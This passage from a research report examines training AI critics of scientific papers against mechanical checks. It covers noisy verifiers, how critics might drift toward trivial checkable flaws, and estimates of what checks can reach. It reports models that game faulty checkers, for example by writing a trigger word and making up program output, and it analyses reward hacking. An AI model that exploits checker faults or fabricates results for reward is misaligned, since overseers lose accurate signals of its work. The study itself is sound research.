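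False positives did lasting damage when the checker accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, which left the model little to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because of what the model wrote alongside them. After "Certainly", it still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, but with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output.

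Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers that contain a trigger, calculated from correct rewards. A positive value means these answers are better than average. In a test with many short phrases as triggers, common phrases led to collapse when the value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value gradually disappeared during training.

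The error rate before training poorly predicted the result. In one experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but both models ended up worse than when it accepted the full range.

### Whether a cheap verifier is enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* studies the errors language models naturally make when they grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Its experiments train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and the largest also on legal and financial questions. Three frontier models serve as the reference for judging both the graders and the trained models. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader gave results within 0.010, on average, of those from the best grader tested, and its grading cost an estimated 1.2% as much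 as the reference models' grading.

A grader's agreement with the reference didn't fully predict how well training went. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the reference. Gemma 4 26B was among the best choices of grader, but training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. Qwen3 8B was also the model being trained, so it may have been lenient toward its own mistakes, but the experiments don't establish the cause. Training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54, left the smallest model well below its starting point.

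This supports the title's claim for some cheap graders but not others. The study doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, and its reference models could share biases with the graders.

### Where the conclusions conflict

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of label errors and argue that most of the contradictions disappear when errors are separated by kind. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse learning. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

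In one study, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and their model still reached 72% on a test where clean training gave 76%. Researchers in another study put the model's own typical wrong answers in the answer key and called noisy data destructive. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction failed there even when it used the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question.

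The account has gaps, though. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted at random, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, perhaps partly because of an unusual training setup. Gupta and Joshi accept that slower learning can cause a permanent loss when the training budget is fixed.

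They also list a disagreement about whether to value precision above all or maximise 1 − a − b, and cite Plesner and colleagues for the former. But Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments don't identify a general preference between precision and recall. Their results with a weaker model judge show only that high recall isn't enough. That judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs but also too many wrong ones, and the model trained with it had a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the model trained with a stronger judge.

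The tests may also account for some of the apparent tolerance for noise. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, and researchers still dispute whether the model had seen the questions before. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found more generally that several published gains shrink or vanish when the models being compared get the same number of attempts and the tests exclude material seen in training.

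### What carries over to critics of research

The arithmetic should carry over to critics of research, because it depends on the reward and the training algorithm, not the subject. Here too, an average error rate could hide a false positive that the critic can learn to exploit.

The reassuring results apply less well to critics, because a critic chooses which claims to make and therefore which weaknesses of a check to exploit, whereas a model that solves a mathematics problem can't choose the question. A critic will probably report p-values that look inconsistent often from the start, since its designers want it to, so it doesn't need to discover a strange trigger word.

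The effect of rewarding false alarms on one-tailed tests would then depend on what else the critic does. If it also recalculates other p-values and finds real errors in the same critiques, I expect a plateau like the one with "Certainly". If it raises false alarms instead of reading carefully, it could get worse.

Tolerance levels such as 20% or 40% don't transfer to critiques either. They come from tasks with one answer and one verdict, whereas a critique contains several claims, which may need different checks with different error rates. Papers with suitable code and data are also scarce, so a critic may train on the same wrong label several times. In *PaperCritic*'s training, for example, each paper appeared twice.

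### Estimating the error rates and watching for patterns

The error rates should be measured on the critic's own claims, because a rate measured on ordinary results is weak evidence of the rate on results a critic chooses to attack. Suppose a critic makes 1,000 claims that one check can test, and the check confirms 300 and refutes 700. People then label 100 claims from each group and find that 90 of the confirmed claims and 10 of the refuted claims are right.

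| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (300) | 270 | 30 |
| Refuted (700) | 70 | 630 |

Scaling up to the full piles gives a false-positive rate of 30/660, or about 0.05, and a false-negative rate of 70/340, or about 0.21. Labeling 200 items would take a little over 30 hours at the pace of the scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues, though a wrong p-value is probably quicker to judge than a general criticism.

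Each check and each common type of discrepancy needs its own estimate of the false-positive rate. A random sample of 200 claims may contain only a handful of one-tailed tests, so even a false-positive rate of 100% among them would barely raise the average. It makes sense to label extra claims for each known benign cause of discrepancies, such as scales with several questions or corrected p-values.

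Undecided claims should be excluded from both the reward and these estimates. Counting them as refuted would produce a false-negative rate of 100% for true claims that are hard to confirm.

The rates also need re-estimating during training, because false positives can spread within 50 steps. A program can sort the critic's claims by check, type of discrepancy and wording, and plot how often each appears. If claims about one-tailed tests rise from 3% to 20% of the total, the critic may have got better at finding real errors, or it may be exploiting a fault in the labels. The reward rises in both cases, so someone has to label some of the new claims by hand to find out which happened.

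When wrong labels are the problem, repairing the check is better than correcting the reward, because reward corrections assume that label errors don't depend on the claim. Mixing in trusted labels is only a partial substitute. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely rescued runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker on every other step. Even then, the models kept using the trigger in most cases.

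After repairing the check, a developer should relabel the stored claims and resume training from a version of the critic saved before it started routinely reporting one-tailed tests as errors. If every critique in a group makes this mistake, the corrected labels lower all their rewards equally, and GRPO has no better critique to reinforce.

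## What share of serious flaws mechanical checks can reach

The reach of mechanical checks is the share of consequential flaws that they can confirm with a given set of materials:

reach = consequential flaws that the checks can confirm / all consequential flaws

No published study appears to have measured what share of serious flaws mechanical checks can reach. Statcheck flags a gross p-value inconsistency in about one psychology paper in eight, but the share of serious flaws it can reach also depends on how many of those inconsistencies changed a conclusion and how many other serious flaws the same papers contained. Any estimate depends on which flaws one counts, what makes a flaw consequential, and what materials the checker has.

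### Why there is no single figure

Retraction notices are one record of serious flaws. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) counts the reasons in 12,651 notices, each of which can give several. Errors or unreliable results appear in 27%, a paper mill (a business that sells manuscripts) or manipulated peer review in 22%, duplicated or manipulated images in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%. A program that compares texts could confirm much of the plagiarism and duplicate publication. This would increase the share of flaws that mechanical checks can reach, but it wouldn't identify any wrong conclusions. Most plagiarism wouldn't count as consequential, because correcting it leaves the conclusions intact.

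The threshold for "consequential" matters just as much. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examines 127 articles on medical studies, 24 of which had published corrections. The corrections covered 38 errors, of which 6 were major, 20 minor and 12 trivial. A major error affects the analysis or interpretation of a primary outcome, and therefore the study's conclusions. One article called an improvement significant when it wasn't, and another gave the study's length as 158 weeks instead of 216. A program with the trial's data could probably confirm both errors. But if every corrected error counted as consequential, only 16% of the total would be major, and the share that checks can reach would mostly reflect minor and trivial errors.

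The invented paper shows how the materials change the answer.

| Problem | Consequential? | Confirmable from the paper alone? | Confirmable with code and data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The degrees of freedom should be 53, not 54 | No | No | Yes |
| The result isn't significant if the excluded person is included | Yes | No | Yes |
| The authors never disclose the exclusion rule | Depends on the reason for the rule | No | Only with the full supplement |
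| Each group had a different experimenter | Yes | No | No |

Two of these problems are clearly consequential. Checks on the text reach neither, while checks with code and data reach one, or 50%. Counting the misprinted degrees of freedom as a third would raise that share to two in three, but the misprint wouldn't change anyone's mind about the paper.

More materials would not solve the problem with the experimenters. If the data record who tested whom, a program can confirm that one experimenter tested the first group and another tested the second. But no recomputation can separate the effect of the experimenter from the effect of the group, because each group had a different experimenter. Separating them would require new participants, with each experimenter testing people in both groups.

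### Errors in 2,500 AI papers

*To Err Is Human*, the largest count of errors in AI research, used a checker based on GPT-5 to examine 1,600 papers from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

To test the flags, the researchers randomly selected 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes (83.2%) and judged 86 of those 263, about a third, to be substantive. The share is probably lower in ordinary papers, because every paper in this sample had a potentially substantive flag. The checker classified 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, including 62 of the researchers' 86.

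The study's definition of "substantive" is also broader than "consequential". It includes mistakes that could change some of a paper's results or the interpretation of its findings, but also mistakes that could confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. One paper lists a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The human reviewer called this substantive because it could mislead readers, though correcting it might not change any results.

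The study calls its errors objective, meaning that each has a clear right answer, but people confirmed them by reading the papers, so a program can't necessarily check them. A program could settle the dataset case by counting rows, if the dataset is available. Another case concerns a proof about neural networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked nodes. The network pools the values of certain nodes into one collection, and according to the proof, two graphs with the same pooled collection must have the same value at each node. A reader can see that this doesn't follow, because pooling discards which value came from which node. To check this with a program, someone would first have to express that insight as a computation.

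The checker put 54.0% of its flags under mathematics and formulas, 31.4% under text, 9.3% under tables and figures, and 5.3% under cross-references. Programs could most easily confirm flags in the last two groups, which make up about 15% of the total, but a wrong cross-reference is rarely serious. The researchers also told the checker not to comment on experimental design, so the study leaves out most of the flaws that are hardest to check mechanically.

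### How SPOT was selected

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more direct source, a benchmark called SPOT that contains 91 errors from 83 papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged these errors, issuing corrections for 59 and retracting their papers over the other 32.

The benchmark drew on a collection of 14,000 withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer comments. A language model kept the reports that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 preprints and 25,378 PubPeer entries. It then removed every report that depended on outside material, such as an image from another paper, code or an external dataset. Restricting the set to recent papers left 273 candidates. The researchers kept only the cases where the paper's authors had admitted the error and a reader could identify it from the paper itself.

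Each step affects what SPOT can show about the reach of mechanical checks. Excluding errors that need code or data removes the flaws for which re-running an analysis is most useful. Requiring authors to admit the error probably removes most disputes about design, because authors can defend a design choice much more easily than a wrong equation. Only two of the 91 errors concern the setup of an experiment. Son and colleagues also filtered duplicated figures, which were so common at first that they might have dominated the dataset, so the proportions of the categories are partly a choice.

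Other collections are more concentrated in particular fields. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, also started from withdrawn preprints and ended with 1,225 papers, half of them in mathematics and about a quarter in physics. They excluded errors that a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript alone, including bugs in code and unreliable raw data. A p-value checker would have almost nothing to check in such a sample, but a program that could check proofs might be able to check much of it.

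Benchmarks with planted flaws can't show what share of serious flaws mechanical checks can reach, because their designers decide how common each type is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserts equal numbers of general, mathematical, numerical and citation errors, except in one paper with too few equations, so about a quarter of the errors are numerical by design. It acknowledges that this mix may not match naturally occurring errors. The filters in *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, mostly removed four kinds of error, including trivial mathematical errors and direct internal contradictions. Text-based checks have the best chance of confirming internal contradictions, so measuring their reach on *FLAWS* would underestimate it.

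### An estimate from SPOT

SPOT is still the best available sample for a rough estimate, because its errors are real and many were serious. The table shows this report's own sorting of SPOT's six categories by what a program would need to confirm an error. Individual errors may differ from the rest of their category.

| Category | Errors | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | Mostly not checkable | A program can test some equations with numbers, but most proofs would first need translation into a formal language |
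| Figure duplication | 27 | Borderline | A program can match two images, but reuse is sometimes legitimate |
| Data inconsistency | 18 | Checkable from text, or with data if a value appears only in a figure | The paper gives two values that should agree |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | Checkable from text or with code and data | A program can recompute a misused value, or run the appropriate test once someone has chosen it |
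| Reagent identity | 3 | Mostly not checkable | A database can help only if the paper gives an identifier |
| Experiment setup | 2 | Not checkable | Missing controls leave nothing to recompute |

Checks with access to the data could reach the data inconsistencies and statistical errors, which make up 22 of the 91 errors, or 24%. Checks that use only the text would reach fewer. Son and colleagues list 48 errors that don't depend on figures. If all 37 equation errors are among them, at most 11 of the 48, or 12% of the total, could be data inconsistencies or statistical errors. The actual number is probably lower, since some of the 11 may concern reagents or experimental setup.

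The largest borderline category is figure duplication, such as two panels that show the same cells under different labels. A program can detect this by rotating and cropping one image and comparing it with the other. But authors sometimes show the same control image twice on purpose, so a match may be harmless. In SPOT, the authors had already admitted that the 27 duplications were mistakes, but a program checking a new paper would have no such admission to rely on. Counting all 27 as checkable raises the total to 49 of 91, or 54%.

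Equation and proof errors could change the estimate almost as much. If programs could confirm half of the 37, the share within reach would rise by another 20 percentage points. Counting all four statistical errors as out of reach would lower the estimate by only four points.

This report therefore estimates that mechanical checks can reach roughly 10% to 55% of serious flaws like those in SPOT. About a quarter seems a reasonable central value when the data are available and nobody formalises the proofs. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 17% to 34% around that value, so the classification contributes more uncertainty than the sample size does.

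Restricting the count to retractions might well lower the estimate. Son and colleagues report that most of the retractions involve equations or proofs. If "most" means at least 17 of the 32, checks that can't handle mathematics would reach at most 15 (47%).

The estimate also leaves out flaws that SPOT excludes. Including errors that only code reveals would raise the share that a checker with access to the code could reach, while including flaws of design and interpretation would lower the share for every checker. If papers like these contained another 91 serious design flaws that their authors never admitted, the central value would fall from 24% to 12%.

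### What human reviewers miss

There are probably many such unrecorded flaws. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The test papers were published randomised trials (according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*), with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted into each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The study compared two kinds of training with no training, and neither kind helped much.

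A list of flaws compiled from human reviews can therefore leave out most of the serious ones, and an estimate of what mechanical checks can reach based on such a list covers only the flaws that people notice. Schroter and colleagues also report that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Those errors would be hard for a program to catch too, because the relevant facts are mostly in other papers.

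The error that reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, in which patients aren't assigned to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, while for each paper under 40% of the others did. Recomputation can't confirm this flaw from the text alone, because someone has to read the description of the method and judge it. With a record of the order in which patients joined the trial, a program could detect a simple pattern, such as treatments that strictly alternate, but not that a doctor saw the next assignment in advance and held back a sicker patient.

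*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar exercise for doctors in training, with ten deliberate errors in each of five manuscripts. The errors broke guidelines on what a medical paper must report. If the error is an omission, a program could search for a required heading or phrase, but deciding whether a paper adequately describes its method usually requires a reader.

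### False data in clinical trials

Materials make the largest difference when the data themselves are false. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) analysed all 526 randomised trials submitted to that journal from February 2017 to March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of each patient's values (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 trials without one (2%). He counted duplicated figures and tables, repeated blocks of values, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, whether or not the authors knew about them.

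He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data seemed bad enough to justify retraction. Of the trials with a spreadsheet, 40 (26%) were zombies, compared with 3 (1%) of those without one.

The comparison exaggerates what the spreadsheets contributed, because Carlisle did not choose trials at random. At first he asked for data only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal asked for it routinely, but only from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The gap was about the same in this later period, when Carlisle found false data in 59 of 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%) and 2 of 75 without (3%). Suspicion can't explain much of that gap, but differences between countries could. If false data had been equally common in both groups, reading the paper alone would have found about one case in 16.

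Carlisle also ran his test for improbable baseline tables, which gives a figure that doesn't depend on comparing different trials. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a p-value above .01, so a program that flagged p-values below .01 would have caught only 12 (16%). Copied values are much easier to see in a spreadsheet than in averages. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, while a paper typically reports means and standard deviations for about five baseline variables.

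Carlisle identified three zombie trials from their text, without a spreadsheet. One reported 23 p-values, 21 of them wrong, and statcheck or a similar program could have confirmed many of these errors if the paper printed the test statistics. Another contained data and graphs copied from a published paper, which a program could confirm by comparing the two papers. The third reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients, and every numerator was even. If each numerator were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. This pattern is improbable but not impossible, and someone first had to think of looking for it.

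It isn't clear how much of the work on spreadsheets a program could do. Carlisle coloured cells by value, sorted columns and looked for repeated sequences, all of which software can do. He also used simulations to estimate how often chance would produce a repeated sequence. Still, he missed false data in some spreadsheets on first reading. In one, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, he found the copied segments only after he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. He says that his decision to call a trial a zombie remained a matter of opinion.

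### Coding errors in economics and political science

Re-analyses in the social sciences provide some evidence that SPOT lacks. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Small teams ran the code, read it and tried alternative analyses. They found coding errors in about 25% of the articles, not counting missing packages and broken file paths.

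The most serious errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations, and a statistical model that differed from the one the article described. Once a person or a critic points out such an error, a program can often confirm it, for example by counting duplicated rows or rerunning the analysis with the corrected label.

Re-running the original code would have missed most of these errors, because the code repeats them on every run. Over 85% of the published claims were reproducible from the shared materials. In 23 cases a team redid the analysis in other statistical software, which produced major differences in 3 cases and minor ones in 10.

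The 25% is not an estimate of the share of serious flaws that mechanical checks can reach either, because some of the errors had no effect on the conclusions, and Brodeur and colleagues don't count the serious design flaws in the same articles. They think the true rate of coding errors is higher than 25%, because the teams may have missed some and only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it. The sample isn't random, though, because most teams chose their article from a short list, although only 3.6% said they chose it because of a prior belief about whether its results would hold up.

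The study also shows how much depends on what counts as a flaw. When the teams made different but reasonable choices, such as adding control variables or excluding outliers, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. The figure fell to 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. A program can run any of these alternatives and report whether the result stays significant, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable and whether a result that depends on one choice is flawed or just uncertain.

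### Sharing data and code

Most papers don't come with data or code. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues took a stratified random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. They obtained both data and code for 20.3% of the papers and neither for 71.7%. Data were available for 54% of papers in political science (including public administration), 39% in economics and finance, and 3% in education.

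If a share s of papers comes with code and data, the average reach is

s × (reach with code and data) + (1 − s) × (reach from text)

If checks reach 40% of serious flaws in papers with shared code and data and 10% in papers without, they reach about 16% overall when 20.3% of papers share these materials, the proportion Miske and colleagues found. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the proportion rose from 59% in 2014 to almost 90% in 2021–2023, and at 90% checks would reach 37% of serious flaws. The 40% and 10% are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that serious flaws are equally common in papers with and without shared materials, though they may be more common in papers whose authors refuse to share.

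A developer can limit a critic's training to papers with code and data, where mechanical checks reach serious flaws at the higher rate. But those papers would come mainly from a few fields, so the critic would see few confirmed flaws from fields such as education.

A check can fail even when the materials are available. With both data and code, Miske and colleagues reproduced the results of 88.1% of papers at least approximately, which they define as within 15% of the original effect or .05 of the original p-value. They reproduced 72.9% when they had only the data and wrote new code from the paper's description, and 38.1% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. The lower rates don't mean that more of those papers are wrong, since a rebuild can fail for many reasons other than an error in the paper.

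Journals can ask for materials before publication, when authors have a strong reason to cooperate. From June 2023 to February 2024, *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent out for review (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

### Run records and raw data

Authors often share only the cleaned data that they analysed. If they dropped inconvenient observations during cleaning, rerunning the shared code reproduces the result without revealing the omission. With the raw data and the cleaning code, a program can count the observations removed at each step and repeat the analysis with them included.

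Run records would let mechanical checks also catch selective reporting, such as presenting the best of ten training runs as typical. A program could compare the reported score with the average of all ten. The records have to be complete, though, and authors could delete runs they would rather not show. Records kept by an outside service from the start of the project would be harder to edit, but authors could still run some experiments elsewhere.

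Raw data and logs would not help mechanical checks catch the problem with the invented paper's experimenters, or any other flaw that comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

### Formal proof checking

Mathematics offers the largest potential gain on SPOT, where equations and proofs make up 37 of the 91 errors. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, unless the small part of the program that does the checking has a bug.

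Most papers contain ordinary mathematical prose, which someone has to translate into a formal language before a proof checker can check it. A failed translation is weak evidence against a paper, because the translator may have left out a step or misread a definition in a correct proof. A proof that nobody has managed to formalise should count as undecided, like an untraced number.

A critic can get a firmer verdict by proving that a specific step is false. Two small graphs are enough to refute a step in the proof about graph networks in *To Err Is Human*. One graph has values 1 and 2 at nodes A and B, and the other has 2 and 1. Pooling gives the same collection, {1, 2}, for both, but the values at A differ. A few lines of code can confirm this without anyone formalising the rest of the paper.

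The counterexample shows that the step is wrong, but the theorem could still be true. The authors might repair the proof, or the theorem might hold if graphs that differ only in the names of their nodes are treated as the same. To confirm a consequential flaw, the critic would have to refute the theorem or show that a main conclusion depends on the broken step. The translation also needs checking, because a critic could refute a slightly different statement from the one in the paper. A person or a language model usually has to judge whether the two statements mean the same thing, so formal checking reduces the need for judgment but doesn't remove it.

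### Better detection by models

Language models have become much better at finding mathematical errors, but this doesn't by itself extend the reach of mechanical checks. In 2025, the best model that Son and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors in the SPOT benchmark, with 6.1% precision. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%) in part of the same benchmark. The tool divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computation, and combines the findings into one report. The model it uses, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2% of those errors in a single call.

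The 21.1% and 89.7% figures are not directly comparable because the newer test covers only equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, while the older figure covers all six categories. Jayaram and colleagues also used a grader that accepts logically equivalent descriptions of an error, and they describe the original grader as stricter. The gap between the tool and the single call is more informative because both were tested on the same 29 errors with the same grader.

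In both studies, a language model compared the critic's report with an error that the paper's authors had already acknowledged, and in the newer one a researcher also audited each grade. This works for a benchmark with known answers, but on a new paper somebody would have to check whether each claimed error is real. Some of the errors that the tool reported to its users evidently weren't. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey after trying it on submissions to ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps in their theory, but only 64.8% described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

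Better detection can still make mechanical checks more useful, because a program can test a claim only after someone has made it. For one mathematics paper, on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. If a critic can express such a counterexample as a computation or a formal proof, a program can confirm it and the reward can be based on the result. If it is written only in ordinary mathematical prose, a mathematician or another model has to judge it, however good the critic was at finding the error.

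## Whether critics come to favour checkable but minor flaws

A critic trained on mechanical checks gets no reward for reporting a serious flaw that no check can confirm. It may therefore learn to look for flaws that checks can confirm, even trivial ones. Drift is this shift during training from flaws that matter more to flaws that are easy to check. The reward would not reveal drift, because the number of confirmed claims can rise while the reviews become less useful.

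Since no published research critic appears to get its reward from mechanical checks, there is no direct evidence for or against drift.

### The argument for drift

The argument has four premises:

1. A critic can make only a limited number of claims about a paper, or spend only a limited amount of effort on it.
2. A claim earns a reward only if a check confirms it.
3. Checks confirm claims about small faults more often than claims about serious ones.
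4. Training makes a critic do more of whatever earns a higher reward.

Together, they imply that a critic will replace claims about serious flaws with claims about small ones.

There is good evidence that critics follow the reward. *PaperCritic*, for example, found far fewer flaws when Ryu and colleagues rewarded precision alone.

The designer partly controls how many claims a critic can make. Kim and colleagues tested a reviewing system based on GPT-5.4 with a maximum of five criticisms per paper and then 15. The average number of criticisms rose from 3.6 to 7.4, and the share of good human criticisms that the system also raised rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. Precision hardly changed, so the system did not use the higher limit to add trivial criticisms. But it was not being rewarded for its criticisms, and a language model graded them. Authors also have limited patience, so a designer will probably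 want some limit.

Checks plausibly confirm small faults more often than serious ones, but there are exceptions. The loss of significance in the invented paper is both serious and checkable. If every paper had several flaws like that, a critic could earn its full reward from serious flaws alone. Small faults seem to be much more common, though. In the large survey of psychology journals, only about a quarter of the articles with an inconsistent p-value had one that affected significance.

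### A worked example

Suppose a critic may make five claims per paper and receives a reward of 1 for each claim that a check confirms. Checks confirm 80% of its claims about small numerical faults, such as misprinted degrees of freedom, so the average reward for such a claim is 0.80. Its conceptual claims, such as the objection that each group had a different experimenter, are right 60% of the time, but checks can confirm only a tenth of the correct ones. The average reward for a conceptual claim is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

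A critique with five numerical claims then earns 4.0 on average, and one with two numerical and three conceptual claims earns 1.78, so training will favour the first. A reader who values a correct conceptual claim five times as much as a correct numerical one would score the first critique 4.0 and the second 10.6.

The gap comes mostly from how often claims are confirmed, not from the critic's skill. Even if all its conceptual claims were right, the critic would earn only 0.10 for each.

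The two kinds of claim would earn the same reward on average only if a confirmed conceptual claim earned about 13.3 times (0.80/0.06) as much as a confirmed numerical one. A weight that large makes training erratic, because 94% of conceptual claims would still earn nothing. If eight critiques of a paper each made one conceptual claim, there would be a 61% chance that checks confirmed none of them, and the critic would learn nothing about such claims from that group.

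Wrong labels would also do more harm. If the checks wrongly confirmed 4% of the false conceptual claims, about a fifth of the large rewards would go to false claims.

The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With a weight of five, the two kinds of claim would be equally rewarding for the critic if checks could confirm 27% of correct conceptual claims instead of 10%.

### Paying for what can be measured

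The same problem arises when an employer pays someone for several tasks but can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic analysis. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests cover.

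In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks. The list of efforts is t, the worker's private cost is C(t), and the employer's benefit is B(t). The employer can't observe t directly and sees only a list of measurements, x = μ(t) + noise. If the wage is a fixed amount plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ and so on, the worker chooses t to maximise

α₁μ₁(t) + α₂μ₂(t) + … − C(t)

The employer's benefit B(t) does not appear in this expression. If effort on a task doesn't affect any measurement, no wage rates can reward it.

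Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case where the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. Raising the pay for one task then always draws some attention away from the others. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even though good measures exist for part of the job.

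The fixed wage has no useful counterpart in reinforcement learning. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but giving a critic the same reward for every critique doesn't change its balance between small and serious flaws.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI training. Each aspect of quality has a true weight w and a reward weight r, which is zero if the evaluation doesn't cover that aspect. The AI divides a fixed budget of effort as if each aspect's weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the reward, rather than the designer's real objective, drives its behaviour. Effort on each aspect has diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the evaluation never get more effort than under the ideal division, and that they get less under fairly general conditions.

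The table applies this model to a critic that looks for three kinds of flaw and earns the same reward for any confirmed one. The numbers are made up. Quality grows with the square root of effort, so effort is proportional to the square of the weight.

| Kind of flaw | True weight | Reward weight | Ideal share of effort | Share if λ = 0.5 | Share if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprints | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5% | 10% | 40% |
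| Serious and checkable | 2 | 1 | 50% | 62% | 58% |
| Serious and conceptual | 2 | 0 | 50% | 28% | 2% |

In both cases, the critic's effort shifts from conceptual flaws to checkable ones. At λ = 0.5, more of it goes to serious checkable flaws than to misprints, but at λ = 0.9, most of it goes to misprints because the reward treats them as equal to serious flaws. Nobody has measured λ for a research critic.

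The second row also contradicts one of the paper's additional results. Wang and Huang state that an aspect gets less than its ideal share of effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. Serious checkable flaws have a reward weight of 1 and a true weight of 2, yet their share rises, because the budget is fixed and some of the effort taken from conceptual flaws goes to them. The error doesn't affect the main theorem.

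A bigger limitation is that the theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. If a critic spent 10% of its effort on conceptual flaws before training and 28% afterwards, it would still fall short of the ideal 50%, but training would have brought it closer.

### When one task helps with another

The opposing view is that learning to verify claims carefully makes a critic better at finding all kinds of flaws, including those no check covers.

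Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). The argument for drift treats checkable and conceptual flaws as substitutes. Wang and Huang build this into their model, where the quality of each aspect depends only on the effort spent on it and all aspects share one budget. Their theorem assumes that no skill carries over from one aspect to another, so it can't be evidence against the opposing view.

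In the invented paper, the tasks could be complements. To check the degrees of freedom, a critic opens the data and counts 55 people instead of 56. It looks for the missing person, finds the exclusion rule and reruns the test without it. If the data file has a column for the experimenter, the critic may also notice that each group had a different one. The critic earns reward only for finding the wrong degrees of freedom and the lost significance, but it learns from this to open the data, which makes the problem with the experimenters easier to find.

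However, a critic limited to five claims could notice the problem with the experimenters and leave it out because a minor misprint would earn more reward. Training could therefore improve a critic's ability to find conceptual flaws while reducing the number it reports.

### Evidence from training on other tasks

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks improves performance on tasks that a program can't verify. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied where the prompts came from and whether the reward came from a program that compared the final answer with a key or from a reward model, a language model trained to predict human preferences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers in open-ended conversation to those of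 a reference model.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
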